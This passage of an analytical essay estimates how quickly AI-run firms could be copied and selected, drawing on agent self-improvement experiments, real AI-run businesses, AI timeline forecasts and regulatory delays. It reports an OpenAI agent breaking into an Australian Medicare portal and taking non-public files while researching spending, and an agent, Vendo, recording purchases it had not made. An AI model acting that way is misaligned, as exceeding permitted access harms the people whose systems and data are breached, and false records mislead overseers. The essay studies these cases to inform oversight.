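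Outside AI judges preferred the first successor's work to the original's in 53.9% of judgments, and the second successor's work in 69.9%. These figures come from only three test tasks, and the first successor did slightly worse than the original on two of them. On two programming benchmarks, scores fell slightly over the two cycles. On a research benchmark, the second successor delivered 50 of 60 papers instead of 31, but the average score of the delivered papers didn't rise. A firm could similarly complete more orders without doing better work on them.

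The difficulty of proposing good workflows limited progress more than the difficulty of judging them. Lee and colleagues found that a stronger model helped less when it only judged workflows than when it also proposed them. Better proposals reduce the number of attempts needed, but each attempt still requires running a whole workflow. Training took another 19 hours on six high-end processors in the first cycle.

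The size of a change to a workflow barely predicted its effect. Small edits could turn a nearly unanimous win into a loss, although some of these reversals may have been luck. If AI-run firms are equally sensitive, a firm that copies 99% of a successful firm's procedures might still perform much worse.

| System | New versions | Time per version | Slowest or costliest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | About 8 hours, two at a time | Testing |
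| AlphaEvolve | Depends on the problem | Depends on the evaluator | Designing the test, which took experts months |
| AIDE² | 99, of which 7 adopted | About 2 hours | Testing |
| Multi-agent self-improvement | 2 | More than 19 hours | Training and running workflows; good proposals limited progress |

Other researchers are trying to learn more from each test, or to avoid testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This addresses a problem in Harris's model, where a very successful program may design poor successors. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) measures the gap between what a population of agents can solve collectively and what its best member can solve alone. Using records from the whole population to decide what to change next produced stronger agents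 at lower cost.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) removes task tests from the loop. In each generation, the agent writes several variants of itself in parallel, discards those that fail a check, and combines the rest into one successor. Skipping these tests could make rounds much shorter, but the loop would have no way to detect a sensible-looking change that made the agent worse.

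### Passing on strategies for cooperation

Firms also have to deal with one another, which tests of single agents leave out. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 language-model agents play a giving game for ten generations. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice the amount given. In the next round, the agents switch roles and have new partners.

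If everyone gave everything, the group's total would roughly double each round. But an agent always ends a round with more if it gives nothing, so giving benefits it only if others reward it later. Donors therefore learn how their partner treated earlier partners. After each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survives, and newcomers see the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

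To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers ran the game twice per generation, so that each agent received in the final round once, and ranked agents by average score. This doubled the evaluation time but made selection depend more on strategy and less on the order of play. Unlike these agents, firms in a market seldom get the same opportunities in turn.

The results depended strongly on the underlying model. Groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over generations and ended up with far more resources than groups based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than groups based on GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups did even better, but the other groups did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which is unsurprising with only 12 agents.

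By the stricter limit, keeping the better half adds at most about one bit of information per generation, or ten bits over the experiment. A written strategy contains far more than ten bits, so most of the content must have come from the models, with selection determining which of their suggestions survived. Changing the model that AI-run firms use could therefore affect how they treat one another more than ten rounds of selection would. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

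### More searchers or more rounds

Because copying is nearly free, an owner can also test many versions at once. OpenAI did something similar to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, about 10,000 agents worked simultaneously for 88 hours, sharing partial results and building on the promising ones. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

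The search used about 880,000 agent-hours, equal to 100 years of work by a single agent. It allowed far fewer successive rounds than a single agent could complete in 100 years, because an agent that builds on another's result has to wait for that result. If a typical step took an hour, the run could fit at most 88 steps in sequence, however many agents took part.

Lo and Zhao's model of search gives an idea of how much parallel work can replace. In the most favorable case, a single variant can close anything from none to all of the remaining gap between current and ideal behavior. The average progress from a round with n variants, measured as the fall in the logarithm of the gap, is then:

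progress per round = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

One round with 10,000 variants achieves about as much as 9.8 rounds with one variant each. If no variant can close more than half the gap, one round achieves only as much as 2.3 single-variant rounds, even with an unlimited number of variants. These figures leave out any learning that follows the search.

A similar calculation applies to traits that vary by degree. Suppose the quality of new designs follows a bell curve around the design they came from, and an owner can run 10,000 tests.

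| How the owner uses 10,000 tests | Expected gain in standard deviations | Time if each test takes 2 hours | Time if each test takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 10,000 | 3.9 | 2 hours | 90 days |
| 100 rounds of 100 | 250 | 8 days | 25 years |

(The calculation assumes perfect tests and as much new variation in every round as in the first. Real improvements would run out long before 250 standard deviations.)

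When a software test takes two hours, running many rounds in sequence is clearly better than testing more candidates at once. If every test takes 90 days, an owner may have to test more firms at once, which helps only modestly. Picking the best of 1,000 firms instead of the best of 10 roughly doubles the gain per round, from 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations, but requires a hundred times as many firms. Shorter tests would allow more rounds, but the results would be noisier.

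Mathematics is especially well suited to parallel search because only one of 10,000 agents needs to find a valid proof, and a computer can check it. No comparable check can confirm that the most profitable of 10,000 firms has the best design, since the top performer in so large a group is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

### Customers as a test

People designed quick, cheap tests for these experiments. A firm has to wait for suppliers, customers and payments, and more computing power would do little to shorten these waits.

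A thousand agents can also attempt the same benchmark repair task without making it harder for one another, whereas a thousand new firms selling the same service would compete for the same customers.

Failure also does more harm outside the laboratory. The researchers could discard a broken agent or return to an archived one and lose only the computing they had already paid for. A failed firm may leave debts and unfinished orders. Its owner could restart the software from an old copy, but would not get back the customers who had left. Owners might therefore try fewer unusual designs than these systems do, including designs that look worse at first but lead to something better.

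An owner could avoid some of this by testing designs on simulated customers or on records of past sales. Rounds might then take hours, as they do in AIDE². But if the simulation rewarded the wrong behavior, faster search would only make the firms adopt that behavior sooner, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

These systems resemble a firm's software more than any other part of it. Agents could revise their own code and working methods many times between one market test and the next, and such revisions account for most of the speed in these experiments. None of the experiments involved starting or closing a business. An owner could run a hundred rounds of software improvement in eight days and use the result to start a single firm, but that firm would still need months of trading before anyone knew whether it was worth copying.

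## How fast AI-run businesses are founded, copied and closed

Since 2025, several companies have let AI agents run real businesses, including office vending machines, a shop, a café and a few small online services. Their records show how long many of the steps in a generation take and which steps still need a person, though none of the companies has published a generation time.

A firm's generation time covers legal registration, opening bank and payment accounts, setting up the agents, reaching customers, trading long enough to judge the results, and deciding to copy. Some of these steps can overlap. An owner can copy a good firm while a bad one is still winding down, so closing a failed firm isn't part of the generation time. However, a slow closure can delay copying if it ties up money that would have paid for new firms.

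### Companies created by the thousand

Setting up agents is already quick. Users of the platform Polsia describe a business idea and pay $49 a month for agents to build and run it. According to Fortune (2026), the agents write software, fix bugs, answer customers and run advertising campaigns. They work every night and email the user a report with a plan for the next day.

A visitor to Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, remarked that 488 companies had started on Polsia within 24 hours and asked how many were real. Polsia's founder replied that the figure counted new users. Each user gets a web page immediately, but the agents build a working application only once the user starts a free trial. The platform was then ten weeks old and had just over 700 running companies. At 488 a day, it would have reached 700 in a day and a half, so either that day was exceptional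 or most sign-ups never led to a running company.

In Warner's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Polsia's founder says that about half of its customers leave in the first month and that many of them only wanted to look around. By comparison, about 20% of new US workplaces close in their first year. Official statistics that counted Polsia's companies would show very high turnover, but little of it would be selection, because the next customer usually brings a new idea instead of copying a company that survived.

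NanoCorp, a similar platform, claims more than 6,000 autonomous companies in a month, according to Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026). The French business site tested the platform in September with a company it had invented, Agent Ready, which would check whether AI agents could find and understand a client's website. NanoCorp's agent searched the web for competitors, refined the idea by questioning the journalists, and suggested prices and ways of finding customers. It then wrote documents describing the pitch, the site's features and the brand. NanoCorp's agents can also build a product, set up payment links and email potential customers, but Journal du Net doesn't list registering a company among their abilities.

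Neither platform's count separates registered companies from web pages, or businesses that earn money from those that don't. Another platform, Matrix, claims that its users created tens of thousands of "0-person" companies in a week. That figure would need the same breakdown before anyone could compare it with official figures for new firms.

New businesses on a platform inherit the software they start from. Polsia's founder says the quality of what its agents build improves every week. The improvement comes from Polsia's own development work, and new companies benefit from it whether or not earlier ones made money. Selection would begin if Polsia found out which companies earned the most and passed their methods on to new ones. It has a reason to do this because it takes 20% of its customers' revenue, although the founder says users own everything the agents build for them.

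### A hundred ideas in two weeks

Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* gives the most detailed account of how an AI-run business starts. An intern at the market-research company told an agent to create a viral app. The agent had to use the company's interview service and build the app on new image-generating models.

The agent first asked 200 people which everyday frustrations they would pay to fix. It grouped the answers into about ten problems, developed ten concepts for each, and tested all 100 in further interviews. People found most daily annoyances bearable and doubted that an app could solve their problems with debt or jobs. The agent settled on helping people with their appearance.

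Its first product, LooksMax, scored users' looks from a photo. In tests, 78% of people called the score actively harmful, and 75% hesitated or refused to pay the $1 fee. The agent replaced it with StyleFits, which recommends outfits, haircuts and colors, and revised the price and features after more interviews. In the last week of the two-week experiment, the agent started advertising. More than 400 people paid a total of $1,293, but the advertising cost $2,000. The average customer would have had to spend 55% more to cover the advertising.

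Choosing one concept out of 100 provides at most 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). But this was a single choice among ideas, made before any of them had customers, and all later changes were revisions to one business. Counting the 100 concepts as firms, or the revisions as generations, would greatly overstate how fast AI-run firms go through selection.

The agent also lost some of what it learned. An early study had suggested that people needed to trust an app before they would pay for it, but the agent ignored this when it built LooksMax and rediscovered it several studies later. A copied business could lose findings the same way, even if the owner copied every file, because its agents may not act on what the files contain.

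### Steps that need a person

Listen's agent couldn't open an advertising account with Meta, which required a selfie and an identity document, or enter the live keys for its payment and database services. It wrote these up as tasks, and Listen's staff carried them out.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company that buys small online businesses and hands them to agents, planned to divide the work in a similar way. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that people would sign the purchase documents, set up banking and file taxes, while the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations.

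Agents can handle much of the other paperwork. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona set up electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. People make the coffee and serve the customers.

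Registering a company online in Britain usually takes about a day. The wait for bank and payment accounts is harder to predict, because a bank may accept one business immediately and question another for weeks. Buying an existing company takes longer than registering a new one but needn't take many months. Skyfall AI began looking for a business to buy on July 20, 2026, and its agents were running two by early September, at most about seven weeks later.

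Owners could avoid some of these delays by registering companies before deciding which designs they will run. They could then copy a successful design into a waiting company on the day they chose to do so. Banks could still cause delays if they wanted to know what the company would sell.

One US state may make the legal steps easier. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, reports a proposal under which a business would need only one human. The effect on copying would depend on how many businesses one person could answer for. Owners would have to find a new person for each copy if the limit were one company. If one person could answer for 1,000 companies, the requirement would hardly slow copying, but that person would have 2.4 minutes per company in a 40-hour week.

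### How many sales a fair test takes

Suppose an owner runs two designs side by side to find out which sells more. If customers arrive independently, the number of sales in any period varies by chance, with a variance equal to its average. For the gap between the designs to be twice its standard deviation, the weaker design must make about this many sales:

sales needed = 4 × (2 + d) ÷ d²

Here d is the better design's true advantage in sales, as a fraction of the other design's sales. If it sells twice as much (d = 1), the test takes 12 sales. It takes 840 if the better design sells 10% more, and 3,280 if it sells 5% more. The evaluation time in days is the number of sales needed divided by sales per day.

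Halving the difference in performance between two designs roughly quadruples the time needed to tell which is better. The first rounds of selection among AI-run firms might therefore be short, because some designs would be far worse than others. Once owners had removed the obvious failures, telling the remaining designs apart would take much longer. An owner comparing 100 designs instead of two would also need more sales to judge them.

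StyleFits gained about 57 paying customers a day during its week of advertising. At that rate, the owner could detect a 10% difference in about 15 days. Each customer cost about $5 in advertising, so a test of two designs would cost about $8,400. More advertising could make the test faster but wouldn't make it cheaper.

Small changes at Mona's café would take much longer to judge. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. At 10 a day, detecting a 10% difference would take 84 days, even if weather and tourism stayed constant. On many days, running the agent cost at least as much as the café took in. The café is clearly losing money, but it would take months to find out whether a small change to its menu or prices had helped.

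A count of early sales also doesn't show whether customers stay. Half of Polsia's customers leave in the first month, so a count in the first week would make the business look about twice as successful as one taken a month later. A subscription business can't learn how many customers will stay until at least the first renewal, however many it has.

### Two months of Steve

On November 9, 2026, Skyfall AI published early results for Steve, its system of agents for running online businesses. Steve had been running two businesses for over two months and a third, too new to judge, for a week. The first had increased its monthly revenue 2.3-fold over the last quarter. The second had stopped a five-year decline and was gaining new customers. Its revenue was still 3% below the level at purchase, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*.

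These results are too early to show how well Steve works. The growth figure for the first business covers a whole quarter, so some of that growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall also has no similar human-run businesses to compare them with. Its July plan allowed six months to double a business's revenue, a more realistic evaluation period than two months.

A human owner sets Steve's goals and approves the most important decisions. For everything else, rules determine whether Steve may act alone, must notify the owner, must ask first, or may not act at all. For example, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. This lets routine work continue without waiting for a person.

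Steve also changes its own procedures. During a website update, two agents kept handing the same task back to each other, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. If Skyfall's businesses share these rules, the five startups the company plans to buy with a new $2 million fund could begin with what Steve learned from the first three, even though they would not be copies of any earlier business.

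### Copying by popular demand

Anthropic's experiment with an AI shopkeeper has run long enough to include some copying. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly because staff persuaded it to sell metal cubes at a substantial loss. By the end of 2025, it rarely had a week with a loss.

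It is hard to tell what caused this improvement. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, had switched to newer models, given Claudius better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering requests. They had also added another agent as chief executive to manage Claudius. This agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the agent. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

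Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened others in New York and London when the first shop had been running for only a few months and couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. It opened the new sites because employees elsewhere felt left out, so the shop was copied without being selected for profit.

People still delivered goods, stocked shelves and approved purchases. They also rescued the agents from bad decisions, including a plan to lock in the price of onions months in advance, which US law forbids. This help kept the experiment going but made the shop's results a poorer guide to how the same agents would do alone.

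*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs went from its first machine at Anthropic to larger businesses, a shop and a café, in about 12 months. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the machine was doing so well after six months that it had started to get boring. By June 2026, he doubted that people could do much better.

This is the closest case to copying a success, but the new businesses differed in kind and needed staff, suppliers and premises. The café also runs on a different model, Google's Gemini, whereas Project Vend used Anthropic's Claude. So far, the success hasn't carried over. Andon Market, the shop in San Francisco, opened in April with $100,000 and had $60,000 left five months later, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna, the agent in charge, chose the shop's staff, but Andon Labs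 formally employs them and guarantees their pay. One clerk said the job was almost like running the store himself, with an AI that had a checklist.

Online businesses may be harder to copy profitably than shops. A vending machine in London serves different people from one in San Francisco, but a copy of an online business like StyleFits would compete with the original for the same customers. The owner would probably have to use the same methods to sell a different product, and the original's success would then be weaker evidence that the new business would succeed.

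### Keeping failures open

An owner can keep an unprofitable business open for as long as the money lasts. Andon Market had been losing about $8,000 a month, so its remaining $60,000 would last another seven or eight months. Andon's founders signed a three-year lease. They can learn a lot from a failing shop, so they have a reason to keep it open that ordinary owners don't. Mona's café spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in its first month, partly on setup, but was still open seven months after it started.

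Legal closure is slow too. Under Britain's Companies Act, a company can apply for removal from the official register only after three months without trading, and the registrar must then allow at least two months for objections. An owner could delete the company's agents in seconds, but the company would stay on the register for about five more months, adding to the delay in official closure figures.

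### New teams in existing firms

A new team inside an existing firm doesn't need its own registration or bank account, and the firm may already have customers for it. According to a profile by Y Combinator, a startup investor, Light Anchor's agents began with small jobs for online shops, such as cleaning up product catalogs. They completed more than 50 jobs within days and were running several whole stores for their owners within three weeks. The agents could start this quickly because the stores were already in business. Light Anchor now owns several stores itself.

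Parts of a business can go through selection even faster. Steve tested several approaches to customer emails, compared the results and wrote the best versions into its instructions. A firm could do the same with sales teams by giving each an equal share of incoming customers and copying the one that sold most. If each team made 1,000 sales a day, the firm could detect a 10% difference in sales in less than a day.

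Such fast tests depend on reliable records. Before a conference in 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent orders to an Andon agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg writes that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A firm that ranked its teams by their own records could copy the team with the least accurate records. Vendo also did worse because it had too many requests at once, so comparing a busy team with a quiet one could be misleading even if the records were accurate.

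### Three estimates of generation time

The table gives the evidence for each stage and how far software could shorten it.

| Stage | Duration | Basis | Can software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal registration | About a day | Usual time for an online application in Britain | Partly, but a person remains responsible |
| Bank and payment accounts | A day to several weeks | Assumption | Partly, but people must pass identity checks |
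| Setting up agents | Immediate for a web page, up to three weeks to run whole stores | Polsia, Light Anchor | Yes |
| Reaching customers | About a week | StyleFits's advertising | Partly, at a cost |
| Evaluation | 15 to 84 days to detect a 10% difference | Calculated from sales at StyleFits and the café | Only by bringing in more customers |
| Decision to copy | Minutes to a month | Assumption | Yes, if a fixed rule replaces a person |
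| Closure (not part of generation time) | About five months | British law | Only for the agents |

The next table combines the stages into low, middle and high estimates, in days. Stages are assumed to run one after another unless stated otherwise.

| Stage | Team, low | Team, middle | Team, high | Firm, low | Firm, middle | Firm, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 50 |
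| Setting up agents | 0 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Reaching customers | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 15 | 84 | 15 | 90 | 180 |
| Decision to copy | 0 | 7 | 30 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| **Generation time** | **1** | **23** | **135** | **24** | **119** | **304** |

For a team, the low estimate assumes the firm already has about 1,000 sales a day per team and software copies the winner under a fixed rule. The middle estimate assumes sales at StyleFits's rate and a week for a manager to decide. The high estimate assumes 10 sales a day, two weeks of setup, a week to find customers and a month to decide.

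For a firm, the low estimate assumes nearly instant bank approval, agents that are ready before registration finishes, and an owner who relies on two weeks of sales. The middle estimate allows two weeks for registration and accounts, and 90 days of trading to see whether customers return. The high estimate assumes that registration and accounts take as long as Skyfall's purchases did. It also allows six months for evaluation, as in Skyfall's plan, and a month each for finding customers and deciding.

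A team's generation time could therefore be from a day to four and a half months, and a firm's from about three weeks to ten months. The shortest times might be possible under very favorable conditions, but no business has yet shown that it can repeat such a cycle.

Evaluation takes up about three-quarters of the middle estimate of a firm's generation time. Removing registration and accounts would shorten that estimate by only 12%, and making setup instant would save one day. If an owner judged a firm after 15 days instead of 90, the generation time would fall to 44 days, but more of the owner's choices would depend on luck.

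All six estimates assume that owners copy a unit once, as soon as they finish judging it. If an owner copies the same firm after 4, 8 and 12 months, the average time from its founding to the founding of its copies is 8 months, twice the time to the first copy. Owners of a rare success would probably copy it repeatedly, so actual generation times could exceed these estimates even if every stage went as planned.

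### Two rounds of copying

None of the owners described above has reported copying its more successful businesses and then copying the best of those copies. Anthropic copied its shop to meet demand from employees, and Skyfall bought its businesses instead of copying them. Andon's move from vending machines to a shop and a café might count as one round of selection under a generous definition. A second round would require copying a successful shop or café, and neither has made a profit yet.

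Most of these businesses are also too young to have gone through two rounds of selection, which would take about eight months at the middle estimate. Steve, for example, had been running its first two businesses for about three months by early December 2026. Project Vend is old enough, but it wasn't set up to copy its most profitable sites.

Someone may have completed two rounds without announcing it. On Product Hunt, one Polsia user mentioned launching three businesses with a co-founder and thinking about "a whole fleet". Andon Labs now offers Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents. According to Slashdot, it opened in September 2026 as a research preview with a waiting list. Platforms like these could make copying much more common. They could also record which business each new one was copied from and how well the original had done, information that official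 counts leave out.

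## How many rounds fit into a transition and into a delayed human response

AI-run firms with a generation time of 119 days, the middle estimate, could go through 15 rounds of selection in five years. But nobody knows whether the transition will last five years, and recent forecasts of AI progress differ by more than two decades.

### Forecasts of the transition

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

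The main evidence Lifland and colleagues give is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

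In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the events of 2025 with the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November 2026, however, AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). It asked about an AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of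 the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project estimates at least a 35% chance that AI will reach a higher level of ability more than a decade earlier, although its definition of that level sets no limit on cost.

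The panel answered six months before METR's estimate, and some of its short-term forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to give the later dates less weight, though progress in software may be a poor guide to when AI will outperform professionals in every other occupation.

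Both forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain capability, but not how quickly owners would hand their firms over to AI or when AI-run firms would make up much of the economy. The transition could also begin before AI reaches either milestone, since agents already run a few small shops and online businesses.

Windows of two, five and ten years cover a wide range of possibilities. Two years fits a case in which AI can automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and many owners adopt it within another year. Five years fits similar progress in AI but slower adoption, because owners have leases and contracts to honor and customers to persuade. Ten years fits a gradual change in which AI takes over one occupation after another. If that change lasted until 2050, more than 90 quarterly rounds would fit into it.

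| Generation time | Where it might apply | Rounds in 2 years | Rounds in 5 years | Rounds in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | Teams inside a busy firm, at best | 730 | 1,826 | 3,652 |
| One week | Teams | 104 | 261 | 522 |
| One quarter | Whole AI-run firms | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Ten years | Human firms | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Uncertainty about generation time affects these counts more than disagreement between forecasters does. The forecasters' longest window is five times their shortest, while the high estimate of a firm's generation time (304 days) is almost 13 times the low one (24 days).

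The table also assumes that the generation time never changes. If it started at three months and halved every year, five years would hold 124 rounds instead of 20, and 64 of those would come in the last year. By then a generation would take less than six days, which is probably too fast for whole firms but not for teams. Rounds could also slow down as the remaining designs became harder to tell apart.

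### From rounds to years

The next table converts the numbers of rounds from the theoretical models into time.

| Change | Rounds needed | One round a day | One round a week | One round a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with one variant per round removes 99% of growth regret | 6.2 | 6 days | 6 weeks | 1.6 years |
| Inherited learning does the same | 22 | 22 days | 5 months | 5.5 years |
| A design with a 10% growth advantage spreads from 1 firm in 1,000 to half | 72 | 10 weeks | 1.4 years | 18 years |
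| Selection alone removes 99% of growth regret | 145 | 5 months | 2.8 years | 36 years |
| Helpfulness comes close to the level selection favors after human control ends | 600 to 2,200 | 1.6 to 6 years | 11.5 to 42 years | 150 to 550 years |
| The right behavior catches up after evaluators reward a slightly wrong one | 1,800 | 4.9 years | 34 years | 450 years |

The 145 rounds needed by selection alone could fit into a five-year transition if each round took a week, but not if each took a quarter. The slow loss of helpfulness would fit into five years only with daily rounds, and then only in the faster cases. Quarterly rounds might be enough for learning and search, which need few rounds, and for strong selection on existing differences. Muir's hens needed four rounds, which would take a year at that pace.

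The figure of 600 to 2,200 rounds comes from a model of AI systems, not firms. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* assumes 50 AI generations per human generation, so in the model the change takes 12 to 45 human generations. Treating each round as a day or a week assumes that firms behave like the model's AI instances and that the advantage per round stays the same when rounds are much shorter.

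The last row shows how slowly competition corrects a bad evaluation. In the example from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a searching population that goes through one round a week would largely adopt the wrong behavior within about six weeks. A rare lineage with the right behavior would take 34 years to catch up through competition. That is longer than any plausible transition, so people would have to correct the evaluation themselves.

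### What changes the answer most

Suppose a design starts in one firm in 1,000 and has a 10% growth advantage in each round of selection, with owners judging firms after 90 days. If copies inherit the design perfectly and every other step is instant, it reaches half of all firms in 18 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Time to reach half of all firms |
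|---|---|
| None | 18 years |
| Growth advantage of 100% | 2.5 years |
| Growth advantage of 1% | 171 years |
| Heritability of 0.3 | 58 years |
| Evaluation after one week | 3.5 years |
| Evaluation after one day | 1.3 years |

Heritability multiplies the growth advantage. If copies keep only 30% of what distinguishes the firms that owners choose, a 10% advantage works like a 3% one. The two are equally important in this sense, but only heritability has an upper limit, which is 1.

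If noise and true quality again contribute equally to results after 90 days, a 10% advantage falls to 3.8% when owners judge firms after a week and to 1.5% when they judge them after a day. Judging after one day instead of 90 makes rounds 90 times shorter, but the design spreads only 14 times faster.

The growth advantage has the largest effect on how long the design takes to spread, which ranges from 2.5 years to 171 as the advantage varies. It still has the largest effect when each quantity changes by the same proportion. A tenfold increase in the advantage, from 1% to 10%, makes the design spread almost ten times faster, while a tenfold cut in evaluation time, from 90 days to nine, makes it spread about four times faster.

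Quick evaluation also speeds up a design's spread much less among whole firms than among teams. The middle estimate for a firm adds 29 days to every round for registration, setup, finding customers and deciding what to copy. With this delay, the design takes 24 years to reach half of all firms. Judging firms after a week shortens this to 18 years, but judging them after a day lengthens it to 39, because each one-day test still requires 29 days of other work.

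### Three months in Australia

The number of rounds that pass before people respond depends on how long they take to notice a harmful change, decide what to do and enforce the decision. In one well-documented case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

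| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |

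OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of past runs and reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

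Most of the delay came before the Australian government knew about the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and about another month to report it, while the agency confirmed the problem within five days of the email. Its staff were strengthening the portal's security by September 14. Faster reporting by the company would have saved much more time than a faster government response.

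The wider response is taking longer. The government had made the breach public by September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister had criticized OpenAI's handling of it. Officials set up a taskforce and began a rapid review, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Even a law that took effect on January 1, 2027 would come more than six months after the breach.

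Three months allows about 90 daily rounds of selection, 13 weekly rounds or one quarterly round. This is only one case, and it involved an agent inside a large AI company, not an AI-run firm. A break-in also leaves records of a specific event. If thousands of firms gradually became less honest about refunds, no single day's records would show it, so people might take much longer to notice. Customer complaints might reveal the change sooner, though.

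### Laws that take years

The European Union's AI Act shows how long it can take to adopt and enforce a law, even when lawmakers act before AI-run firms are common. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, the EU published it in July 2024, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which has since been updated.

Some of the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI, including risk management and human oversight, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. The 16-month postponement alone would allow 70 weekly rounds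 of selection, almost enough for a design with a 10% advantage to spread from one firm in 1,000 to half of all firms.

Many AI-run firms would never have to meet these duties, which apply only to particular uses of AI, such as hiring. A firm that sells clothes through a website might not use AI in any of these ways.

In the United States, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline proposes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and fines for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The government could also order a company to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

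In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate one bill the strongest of three current bills but consider its timing its biggest problem. Its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. AI may already be able to automate all white-collar work by then, according to the AI Futures Project.

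The next table shows how far a harmful design could spread, starting from one firm in 1,000, before people responded. With reliable results, the design has a 10% advantage in every round, however short. With noisy results, its advantage falls to 3.8% in weekly rounds and 1.5% in daily ones.

| Delay | Quarterly rounds | Weekly, noisy | Weekly, reliable | Daily, noisy | Daily, reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
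| 3 months (the Medicare case) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 84% |
| 18 months (most SAFE AI Act measures) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 63% | 76% | Over 99% |
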